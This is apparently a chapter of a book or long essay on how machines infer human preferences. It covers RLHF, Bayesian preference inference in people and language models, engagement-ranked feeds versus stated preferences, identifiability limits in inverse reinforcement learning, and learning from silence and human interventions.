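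Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots using people's choices among possible answers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Long Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank several answers to the same request. The researchers fitted a reward function to the rankings and trained the language model to score well on it. Other people then preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

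The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. If 73 per cent of judgements favour answer A, all the raters may lean slightly towards A, or about three quarters of them may strongly prefer A while the rest strongly prefer B. The formula gives A the same one-point lead in both cases, so a reward function fitted to pooled comparisons does not describe any particular person. The reward function is also fixed once training begins, so a chatbot that maximises it is closer to Russell's standard model than to an assistance game.

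In 2026, comparisons are one of several sources of training for chatbots. Developers often skip the separate reward function and adjust the language model directly to make the preferred answers more likely, a method called direct preference optimisation. Language models now make many of the comparisons in place of people. For mathematics and programming, developers reward answers that a program can check. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes combining automatic checks for reasoning problems with preference-trained reward functions for general helpfulness. A correct proof is not evidence of anyone's preferences, so as training on automatically checked answers grows, people's choices supply a smaller share of what a model learns. The model mostly has to work out what a particular user wants after training, from the conversation and any stored history.

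### How people infer each other's preferences

People infer each other's preferences from choices all the time, which makes them a natural standard for machines. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tests whether they do so by Bayesian inference. Its model assumes that a person is more likely to choose the bag of sweets whose contents they value more in total, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's preferences from the choice.

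Suppose each kind of sweet is worth 1 or 2 to the chooser, and the observer starts with a 40 per cent probability that sweet X is worth 2. If the chooser picks X over one other sweet, the probability rises to 51 per cent. If she picks X over two others, each in its own bag, it rises to 56 per cent. If X comes in a bag with a second sweet and she picks that bag over a single sweet, it rises only to 45 per cent, because she may have wanted the other sweet or more sweets.

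In the first experiment, 85 students ranked 47 such choices. Half saw bags of sweets and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked X, while the others saw sets of electric shocks and judged how well the chooser tolerated shock X. The model had no parameters fitted to the answers, but its ranking correlated with the average human ranking at 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. Changing the formula for the random part of choice from the Boltzmann form to a bell curve made almost no difference.

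Jern and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, based only on how likely the choice would be if the chooser liked X best. For sweets, its correlation with the human ranking was −0.51. Someone offered a single bag is certain to take it, so the simpler rule treats this choice as excellent evidence that she likes what is inside. The students ranked it as the weakest evidence because she had no alternative, just as the walk round the rug was uninformative when a chair blocked the rug.

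The second experiment, with 160 people online, included a case that earlier psychological theories could not settle. Lee takes a bag with X and one other sweet and turns down two bags of two sweets each. Rachel takes X alone and turns down two single sweets. Lee gave up more, but Rachel's choice had fewer possible explanations. Participants thought that Rachel's choice was slightly better evidence of liking X, as the model predicted. In the third experiment, 30 people judged that someone who made the same choice repeatedly probably liked X more than someone who made it once. This judgment would be irrational if the participants believed that others always choose the best option, so they evidently expect some randomness in people's choices.

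Participants differed in ways the averages do not show. For 21 of the 39 participants whose rankings of shocks Jern and colleagues analysed, a rule based on a single feature of the choice fitted at least as well as the Bayesian model. The experiments show that people's conclusions resemble Bayesian ones, but because the choosers were imaginary, nobody could check whether the conclusions were true.

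Real choices also involve effort. *The naïve utility calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues) proposes that even young children assume that other people weigh expected rewards against costs. If a girl takes the biscuit on the low shelf and leaves the cake on the high one, she may prefer biscuits or she may be a poor climber. An observer can infer that she climbs poorly if they already know she loves cake, or that she prefers biscuits if they know she climbs well. *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (Jara-Ettinger, 2015) reports four experiments with 96 children aged five and six, who could make inferences of this kind in both directions. The children could also design tests, such as deciding where to put treats to find out who could climb.

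Even before they can talk, children seem to infer how much someone values a goal from the effort spent reaching it. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants a character that reached two goals equally often but worked harder for one, by clearing a higher barrier, crossing a wider gap or climbing a steeper slope. The infants then watched it choose between the goals. Liu told MIT News that they looked longer when it chose the one it had worked less for, which suggests that they were surprised. *Dangerous Ground* reports that one-year-olds also expect a character to value a goal more if it risked a longer fall to reach it. Looking time shows which outcome infants found less expected, but not how much they thought the character valued each goal. Effort was the only clue to the character's preference in the first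 study, and danger in the second, so counting how often it chose each goal would not have been enough to infer that preference.

### Whether language models can do it

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests how well an assistant can infer a simulated traveller's preferences from the traveller's choices. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the traveller chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, stops and price. For each of these features, the traveller has a strong preference, a weak one or none, and these preferences stay fixed. There are only 624 possible travellers, so a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly, and its score is the best that any assistant could expect.

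On new sets of flights, this program picked the traveller's favourite 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Guessing would score 33 per cent, and people who played the assistant improved from 39 to 47 per cent. Eight language models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, scored between 37 and 58 per cent after five rounds, and most had improved little since the first. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains that models without special training often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everybody wants the cheapest flight.

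Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models further, in two ways. Some copies learned from an oracle that always recommended the flight the traveller would choose. Others learned from the Bayesian program, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The second group did better:

| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
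| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The model learned more from the Bayesian program's guesses, including the wrong ones, than from an oracle's right answers, because the oracle's first recommendation depends on preferences that the model cannot yet know. The program's first recommendation depends only on what the traveller has already done. Although the Bayesian training covered only flights, it also raised Gemma's accuracy from 37 to 66 per cent at recommending hotels, and from 54 to 73 per cent at choosing real products in a simulated online shop.

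The simulated travellers never made mistakes, but when 500 people stated their flight preferences and then chose flights, their choices did not always match what they had said. Every assistant did worse with these people than with the simulated travellers. The untrained models began well, because most people like cheap flights, but didn't improve. The models trained on Bayesian guesses did improve, and they also beat the Bayesian program. That program ruled out any set of preferences that conflicted with even one choice, so a single careless choice could permanently eliminate the correct set.

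Good recommendations don't prove that a model tracks what the user might want, which was the objection to trained models in the discussion of assistance games. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that they could read estimates of the traveller's preferences from the flight models' internal activity. They then replaced that activity with a pattern typical of a different preference, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should, and only then. The Bayesian-trained Gemma model was right 77 per cent of the time, and the model trained on correct answers 52 per cent, close to chance. Training can therefore give a language model something like a posterior that it partly relies on. The edit had to cover 33 positions in the text and eight layers of the network to have an effect, so engineers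 could not inspect or correct this posterior as easily as an explicit list of probabilities.

The models in these two studies are small or old. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large models approximate Bayesian updating fairly well by default, with predictable deviations, but the task was to judge evidence in simulated trials, not to infer preferences. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the language model proposes possible preferences and estimates how someone with each would act, and a separate calculation then applies Bayes' rule.

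Four features also cover few of the things a person might care about in a flight. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) describes preferences in ordinary sentences. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, attempts a task, compares its attempt with what the user did and writes preferences that would explain the difference. It revises these up to three times, splits them into simple parts and drops any part that the user's other work doesn't support.

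In one test, ten simulated users collected coloured shapes on a small grid, and PREDICT, a program that puts users' preferences into words, saw five examples from each. On a scale where 0 means acting with no knowledge of the user's preferences and 100 means knowing them exactly, PREDICT scored about 69, and a network trained to copy the users' moves scored about 3. In a second test, PREDICT learned how simulated users liked their emails and summaries written, and scored 41 points higher than an earlier method that also put preferences into words. But showing the language model the user's past writing worked as well as PREDICT for emails and better for summaries. Users often wanted summaries in a particular format, such as a screenplay, which is easier to copy than to describe. GPT-4o also simulated the users in the writing test, so the task may have been easier than it would be with real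 people.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, built a larger test with 290 household preferences, such as washing fruit before cutting it or keeping eggs in the fridge. The machine sees three episodes of a simulated person's behaviour and then receives a vague instruction in a different room. The main experiments covered preferences about where to put things, how to handle them and what order to do tasks in. GPT-5.5 named the right preference 85 per cent of the time when given a written log of the three episodes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 58 per cent of the time when given video.

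The researchers also withheld the episodes to see how many preferences the models could guess. GPT-5.5 still named 82 per cent of the preferences about placement and handling, compared with 92 per cent with the episodes. For the order of tasks, its accuracy fell from 78 to 19 per cent. So the high score for placement and handling mostly reflects common sense about kitchens, and the preferences about order are the better test of learning from behaviour.

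A model that can state a person's preference can usually act on it. Xu and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn each plan into the correct one. Correct plans for placement and handling tasks averaged about 16 steps. GPT-5.5's plans needed 6.1 edits when it planned directly from the episodes of behaviour, 2.4 when it first wrote down the preference it had inferred, and 0.1 when the researchers told it the preference. Inferring the preference was therefore much harder for GPT-5.5 than acting on it. However, the simulated people were designed to follow their assigned preferences, and the researchers selected the relevant episodes in advance. A household robot would have to find the relevant episodes among months of ordinary and inconsistent behaviour.

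### What people choose and what they say they want

The mismatch between people's words and their choices, a nuisance in the flight experiment, affects what hundreds of millions of people see on social media. Feeds mostly rank posts by how likely the user is to click, reply or share, which treats those acts as revealed preferences.

Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's feed in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected ten posts chosen by the ranking algorithm and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it. Of the political posts, 62 per cent of those chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Hostility to the other political side appeared in 46 and 38 per cent respectively. Users valued the algorithm's selection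 as a whole about as much as the chronological one, but they wanted its political posts less, even though people react to such posts.

Milli and colleagues also ranked the same posts by the users' answers. This ranking reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people fewer posts from the other side. The audit covered one platform for a few weeks, and the researchers did not run the alternative feed, so they could not tell whether people would have been happier with it months later. Survey answers can also mislead, because people may describe the reader they would like to be.

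Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2022) modelled how even a platform designed only to benefit its users could fail to do so by learning from their behaviour. Each user in the model has reflective preferences, which determine whether she opens the app, and impulsive ones, which can keep her scrolling once it is open. The platform's only data is how much she watches.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the difficulty. A session begins with five clips that are each worth 1 to her reflective side. Every clip after that is worthless and wastes time worth 0.2. She watches the next worthless clip with probability q, which depends on how hard the clips are to resist, so she watches q/(1 − q) of them on average. With q = 0.5 she averages six clips a session and gains 4.8. With q = 0.9 she averages 14 and gains only 3.2. She would also average 14 clips if the platform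 offered 13 good ones at q = 0.5, but she would gain 12.8. If the platform raised q to 0.97, a session would average 37 clips and leave her worse off, so her reflective side would stop opening the app and her viewing would fall from its highest point to zero.

The model explains how people can spend hours on a service, get little from it and then suddenly quit. It does not estimate how many users behave this way. It also assumes that only the reflective side's preferences count, which is a value judgement. Someone who scrolls for an hour after work may be resting, and may call it a waste of time only because she thinks she should.

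A machine can treat both a person's clicks and her words as evidence of her preferences, each with its own pattern of error, without a general rule for which to trust. It can also look for choices she made away from the temptation. Setting a time limit, or deleting an app and reinstalling it a week later, reveals more about what she wants from the service than another hour of scrolling does.

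## What behaviour alone cannot settle

A record of someone's scrolling, however long, can't show whether she wanted to scroll or failed to stop. One reason is that people with different preferences can behave identically, even if they all plan perfectly. Varied evidence can remove much of that ambiguity. But people also make mistakes, and their behaviour doesn't show which acts were mistakes. A machine therefore has to make some assumption about those mistakes to infer what people prefer.

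### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

As Ng and Russell recognised, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Excluding it still leaves many reward functions that fit. Some differences between them don't matter. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no decision. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which other differences behaviour cannot reveal.

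It leaves open any set of payments that cancel. Suppose a person moves between rooms and has a discount factor of 0.9. Now change her reward function so that walking into the kitchen earns an extra 900, each further step there costs 100, and walking out costs 1,000. If she leaves at the next step, the cost counts as 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, which cancels the gain. Longer visits cancel too. The new function seems to describe someone obsessed with kitchens, but it produces the same behaviour as the old one. Researchers call such a change potential shaping, and its general form is

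R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the present state, a the action, s′ the next state and Φ any function that gives each state a number (here 1,000 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere).

Behaviour also does not show how reward is divided among the possible results of one action. Suppose a woman's bus is late half the time. If arriving on time is worth 10 to her and arriving late is worth 0, taking the bus is worth 5 on average. It is also worth 5 if she prefers arriving late and the two values are swapped. If walking is worth 4.5, she takes the bus in either case.

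This ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if a person chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, a machine that assumes this and has unlimited data will rank all policies as she does. Someone who never errs reveals less, because her behaviour shows which action is best but not how much worse the others are.

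A machine that has learned the wrong reward function can make mistakes when it applies that function under new conditions. If the bus improves and is late only 40 per cent of the time, it is worth 6 to someone who likes punctuality and 4 to someone who hates it. A machine that had settled on the wrong reward function would now have the woman walk because the service had improved. If a machine plans with a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, the kitchen rewards no longer cancel. A one-step visit gains 10 and a permanent stay about 91, so unless the person's other rewards are large, the machine will go to the kitchen and stay there. Skalse and Abate proved that, however small such a change is, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour are as wrong as possible under the new conditions.

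That is a worst case. Hardly anyone likes being late, and a sensible prior would reflect that, but then the prior settles the question rather than the behaviour. It would be more reliable to gather another kind of evidence, either by asking the woman whether she would rather arrive on time or late, or by watching what she does after the timetable changes. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two kinds of evidence with different ambiguities always narrows the possibilities further than using either alone. They add that most kinds of evidence have similar ambiguities within a single environment, which is a reason to observe people in several.

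If a person always picks the better of two options, a machine can learn from her choices how she ranks the options, but not how strongly she prefers one to another. It needs to know the strength of her preferences to evaluate gambles such as the bus. If she makes mistakes in the way the Boltzmann formula describes, the machine can infer that strength from how often she makes them. In theory, then, a machine can learn more from a person who makes mistakes than from one who doesn't, provided it knows exactly how she makes them.

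### The losing chess player

In *If We Succeed*, Russell points out that a chess player who loses must have made a move that led to a forced loss. A machine that assumed perfect play would conclude that she wanted to lose. Russell infers that the machine must account for how people actually think. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why the machine can't work out how she thinks from her games alone.

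They describe a person by two unknowns. Her reward function R is what she wants, and her planner p is whatever turns her wants into a policy, including all her biases and lapses. The machine sees only the policy π = p(R). To give it the best possible chance, suppose it already knows the move she would make in every position, so that further games could teach it nothing. It then looks for a pair (p, R) that produces this policy, and finds several:

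| What she wants | How she chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Looks a few moves ahead and sometimes errs |
| To lose | Plans for the opposite of what she wants, with the same lapses |
| Nothing | Plays these moves whatever she wants |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Always picks the move she wants most at that moment |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | Always picks the move she wants least at that moment |

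All five explanations predict every move correctly. If she wins most of her games, the record rules out a perfect player who wants to lose, but not a player who wants to lose and always chooses the moves that serve that goal worst. Every reward function is consistent with her moves, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and makes those moves anyway.

Watching her in new surroundings would help in the bus example, but it doesn't help here, because the same explanations fit whatever she does next. The machine could also serve her badly. Whatever policy it follows on her behalf, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

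### Why simplicity does not help

Any set of data fits endlessly many theories, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring the simplest. "She wants to win and sometimes errs" certainly sounds simpler than "she wants to lose and plans backwards". Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and on that measure the advantage disappears. Their argument has four steps:

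1. Running any explanation that fits produces her policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. The last three explanations in the table need only a few lines on top of the policy. "She wants nothing and plays these moves anyway", for instance, is the policy plus a reward of zero. They are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.
3. The sensible explanation also has to specify which moves are mistakes and how bad they are. The policy doesn't contain this information, so the program is probably longer.
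4. Reversing the sign of the reward function, and having the planner reverse it back, turns the sensible explanation into its opposite. The new program fits just as well and is hardly any longer.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples of how intricate human error is. Irrelevant numbers, for instance, seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture is less convincing for chess, where "search a few moves ahead for a win" may well be the shortest description of how someone plays. But the fourth step is proven, provided such small changes need little extra code in the programming language, and it is enough by itself to show that we cannot distinguish what she wants from the exact opposite by preferring short programs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not fix this.

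Yet people can usually tell whether a chess player was trying to win. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong. A machine needs such assumptions too. Any model of human error will be partly wrong, so it matters a great deal how inaccurate the model can be and still be useful.

### How accurate the model of the person must be

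Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the machine's model of the person leave the machine's conclusions intact when data are unlimited. If the machine assumes perfect planning, none do. If it assumes the Boltzmann formula, it still finds the best policy as long as the action the person takes most often in each situation is the best one, so it can be misled by someone who gives in to a doughnut shop every day but not by someone who gives in occasionally. If the machine also has to rank the other policies correctly, it can be wrong only about β, which only scales the rewards it infers. The harm from a wrong β described earlier arose because the machine had observed only a few acts.

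None of the usual models is robust to even a small error in the discount factor or in how actions lead to results. The kitchen example shows why, because its payments cancel at only one discount factor. Skalse and Abate also found that slightly misreading the person's behaviour can make the inferred reward badly wrong. They acknowledge that their proof of this relies on people who care very little about anything, whom a machine is unlikely to meet.

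Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a warning. Where actions vary continuously, as in steering, they can construct, for any set of demonstrations, a person who behaves almost exactly as the machine's model predicts but whose true θ is far from the one it infers, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They do this by making the person, for certain values of θ, enormously more likely to take precisely the actions in the data. Real people are very unlikely to behave like this.

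They then add an assumption called log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if an action becomes less popular as θ rises, it does not become popular again as θ rises further. Under this assumption,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ is the inferred one, and c measures how sharply behaviour depends on θ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the person's behaviour departs from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations she meets. Halving D halves the largest possible average error. For a short-sighted person, D is at most proportional to the machine's error about her discount factor, but the multiplier includes 1/((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)), where γ̃ is the assumed factor and γ* is hers. That is about 100 if both are near 0.9 and 10,000 if both are near 0.99, so the guarantee is much weaker for people who plan far ahead.

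In the experiments, some simulated people crossed grids containing lava while overestimating their control or undervaluing the future, and others landed a simulated spacecraft. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing the landing game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they moved far enough sideways to reach the pad. The machine's error about the reward fell as the researchers shifted its model of the pilot from near-perfect towards an imitation of these players. But each experiment left only one number unknown, such as the position of the landing pad, so there were few ways for the inference to go wrong.

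Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be numerically close and still lead to very different behaviour. Hong and colleagues accept that small differences can grow in a new environment, so their bound on θ doesn't limit how badly a machine might serve someone. The negative theorems concern the worst reward function that fits the evidence and reveal little about the likely ones. Neither paper shows how often ordinary preferences are among the dangerous cases.

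Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that a wrong model of a person's irrationality harms a machine's inferences more than the irrationality itself. The paper compares machines given the correct type of irrationality for a simulated person with machines that always assume the Boltzmann formula. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy far more than differences between types of irrationality did, and some irrational people were easier to learn from than rational ones. In one example, a person who can look only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further off. A machine that assumes she has full foresight infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. The losses that Baur and colleagues found when a machine overrated demonstrations fit this pattern.

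### Where the assumptions can come from

Designers can build into their model of a person a bias that psychologists have described. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* does this for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is divided by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so a person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23, so she prefers to wait for the $110. She plans to be patient, then changes her mind when the day comes. If she doesn't foresee this, she walks past a doughnut shop on her way to a vegetarian café and buys a doughnut. If she does, she takes a longer route to avoid the temptation.

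In one test the simulated person ended up with doughnuts on two walks out of three, yet the model gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café. In an experiment, 120 people first saw walks that suggested a liking for the café, then judged walks similar to those in the test. They too rated temptation as the best explanation. These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the model assumes that a person's real preference is the one she has before delay distorts it. Somebody who thought that only the moment of eating counts could interpret the same walks as showing a preference for doughnuts.

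A machine that assumes the wrong human bias can do worse than one that assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A machine that attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

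Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that either her goals in some of those tasks are known or she plans close to optimally. When some goals are known, the method first trains a neural network to predict her actions from those goals, then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the rewards in the other tasks until the predictions match her actions. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the loss from the network's imprecise planning far outweighed the gain. Schwarzer and colleagues' supervised method avoids the imprecise planner, but it too needs examples with known rewards.

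In chess, it is easy to get examples where the player's aim is known. An experimenter could pay her to win, find out how far ahead she can calculate, and apply the result to games where her aim is unknown. This method is weak because it assumes that she errs in the same way in every task. A strong chess player may be bad at estimating deadlines, and Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

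Evidence from psychology can also rule out planners that behaviour alone can't. If a player avoids shallow traps but falls into deep ones, limited foresight explains her losses without assuming that she wants to lose. The same games would fit a planner that wants to lose but chooses the moves it expects to serve that goal worst, but there is no evidence that human minds work like that. Some researchers go further and treat biases as the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it equates people's goals with those of evolution. Russell adds that people act within layers of commitments. Someone choosing a word is also writing an introduction and finishing an essay, and a machine that treats each word as a separate choice will misinterpret her behaviour.

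How a person reaches a decision can be evidence too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want Bob's money and believe that she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confident manner, that he does. Either would lead her to call. Knowing whether she relied on her cards or on Bob's manner would help to show which she wants. An engineer could read this from a computer program's code, if the names in the code mean what they appear to mean, but nobody can yet read it from a person's brain.

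Language models are a newer source of assumptions, because they learn from human writing how people explain one another's successes and lapses. They can supply a great deal, as GPT-5.5 showed when it guessed most of the household preferences in Xu and colleagues' test without seeing any behaviour. However, nobody chooses these assumptions individually, and not everyone shares them. In 1984 Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a model that has learned one way of explaining behaviour may misjudge people who use the other.

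### People without a single ranking

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a reward function to find, even if the evidence cannot identify it. *The Specification Trap* rejects this assumption, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A website's moderators, for instance, have to weigh free expression against users' safety. On Berlin's view, there are no correct weights for them to discover. A utility function ranks any two outcomes or treats them as equal, so if Berlin is right, no utility function can fully represent what people value.

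The usual technical reply is to give the machine a set of utility functions instead of one. The machine ranks one option above another only if every function in the set does, and treats the two as incomparable if the functions rank them differently. Suppose a patient can have 24 months of life mostly in hospital, 12 months at home, or 10 months mostly in hospital. If she values both time and being at home, the machine can reject the third option without deciding how many months of life she would give up to be at home.

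Incomparable options also differ from equally good ones, and behaviour can sometimes show the difference. If the patient were exactly indifferent between 24 months in hospital and 12 at home, adding a month to the hospital option would break the tie. If she can't compare the two, she may still be unable to choose after the extra month is added. But, as with shutdown decisions, the machine can observe this only if she is allowed to say that she can't choose.

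*The Specification Trap* answers that the machine must still act, whether by applying hidden weights, picking arbitrarily, or asking the person, and that asking about every decision is impractical. It describes the options fairly, but they are less damaging than it suggests. A person with two incomparable options also has to pick one, and picking arbitrarily doesn't make the choice a mistake. The machine doesn't have to ask every time, because many decisions involve no incomparable options and many others matter too little to justify a question.

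A series of arbitrary picks is more worrying. A machine could give up 24 months in hospital for 12 at home, and later give those up for 23 months in hospital, which is worse than the original 24. It could avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. But its choices would then depend on its past as well as on the patient's preferences. The main theorems about assistance games do not cover such a machine, because they assume one shared reward function. The machine would also have to infer a set of utility functions from behaviour that is often not enough to identify even one.

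## Inaction and permission

People often affect outcomes by allowing them. The patient with the two treatments has not cancelled her surgical appointment, and she has signed a consent form. A machine can learn something about her preferences from both facts if it can estimate what she would have done had she objected. Neither proves that she wants surgery, since people forget appointments and consent to procedures they dread.

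Silence is evidence of a preference only if people who have that preference stay silent more often than people who don't. A patient's failure to cancel an appointment is strong evidence that they want it if they always cancel unwanted ones, but it is no evidence if they never open the hospital's letters.

### Trainers who reward and trainers who punish

Many dog trainers give a treat for a correct move and do nothing after a wrong one, so their silence signals a mistake. When an owner only scolds, silence means the dog did well. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) presented a learning program that accounts for this difference. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) added larger studies.

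In their model, the trainer judges whether an action was right and gets it wrong with probability ε. If she thinks it was right, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise rewards it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. Therefore

P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻,

P(silence | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the machine thinks its action was equally likely to be right or wrong. The trainer then says nothing:

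| Trainer | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Probability that the action was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The basic program, SABL, must be given μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. An extended version, I-SABL, estimates them. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in some situations, the program can calculate how often the trainer stayed silent there after right and wrong actions. It then uses those rates to interpret her silences in other situations.

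Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats. A rat appeared every two seconds from one of twelve points, and the dog ran in one of four directions. The trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. In the first study, which 71 people completed for at least one dog, SABL learned all twelve responses in 53 per cent of sessions. Two programs that treated feedback as scores of +1 and −1 did so in 17 and 19 per cent. SABL's advantage came from how it handled explicit feedback, because the researchers had set it to expect a trainer who both rewards and punishes, and it therefore ignored silence. The second study tested the use of silence by comparing SABL with I-SABL. Among the 26 people who completed it, I-SABL learned all twelve responses in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent.

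Trainers mostly rewarded in 125 of the 227 volunteer sessions, both rewarded and punished in 93, and mostly punished in only six. However, the researchers had recruited the volunteers partly from dog-training forums. When they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to do the same task, trainers both rewarded and punished in 86 per cent of sessions and mostly rewarded in 11 per cent. A machine that always interpreted silence the same way would misinterpret many of these trainers. Some trainers also changed their habits partway through a session, which the model does not allow for.

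### Leaving the machine in control

A supervisor who watches a self-driving car and keeps her hands off the wheel is also silent. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed that the car should take this as a sign that its driving is good enough. The method, which they describe more fully in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), gives every action in every situation a cost. The program adjusts these costs to satisfy three conditions as nearly as it can:

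- actions that the supervisor let pass cost no more than a fixed threshold;
- the last few actions before she took over cost more than the threshold;
- each action she took while driving costs less than the alternatives.

The threshold makes this different from imitation. The supervisor might have taken a bend wider than the car did and still not have minded the car's path. Her silence shows that the car's action was acceptable, but not that it was the best one.

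Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn. They compared it with HG-DAgger, which learns only from the moments when the supervisor is driving. HG-DAgger stopped crashing sooner, after 223 samples of her driving, compared with 311 for the new method. But it kept weaving, and scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerky steering, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for a human driver. HG-DAgger had learned only from the supervisor's recoveries, which take sharp steering, while the new method had also learned from the smooth stretches when she did not intervene.

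This supervisor had instructions to step in as consistently as she could. In simulation, supervisors who stepped in too late taught the car little, because it counted bad driving as acceptable. Those who stepped in too early kept it from making mistakes it could learn from. With an erratic simulated supervisor, the car's performance leveled off well below the best possible.

Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, published in 2025, replace the fixed threshold with a model of why people step in. In simplified form, the probability that a person takes over is

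Φ(gain − c),

where the gain is how much better her own action would be than what she expects the robot to do, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero. Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. Let the gain be 3 if the jar is glass and she expects the robot to hit it, 0.5 if it is plastic and she expects the same, and 0 if she expects the robot to miss.

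| Jar | Effort c | Silent if she expects a hit | Silent if she expects a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, controls in her hand | 1 | 2% | 84% |
| Plastic, controls in her hand | 1 | 69% | 84% |
| Glass, controls across the room | 4 | 84% | almost 100% |

Her silence is strong evidence only in the first row, where a collision would matter to her and she could easily prevent it. Even there, it is evidence of what she expected the robot to do, because people have to decide whether to intervene before they see its next move. Someone who trusts a clumsy robot too much will stay silent until the glass breaks.

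On a real robot that had to fit a block through a tight hole, MILE reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three supervised attempts each, while competing methods improved little. In a study with ten people, it predicted when they would take over better than an ordinary neural network. These results are better evidence than the simulations, because the simulated person stepped in according to MILE's own model. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model accounts only for the present moment, whereas a person may wait to see if the robot recovers. It also assumes that people know how the robot will behave.

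### Defaults and inertia

The trainers and supervisors in these experiments were watching because that was their task. Outside the laboratory, people leave things as they are for years without deciding to do so.

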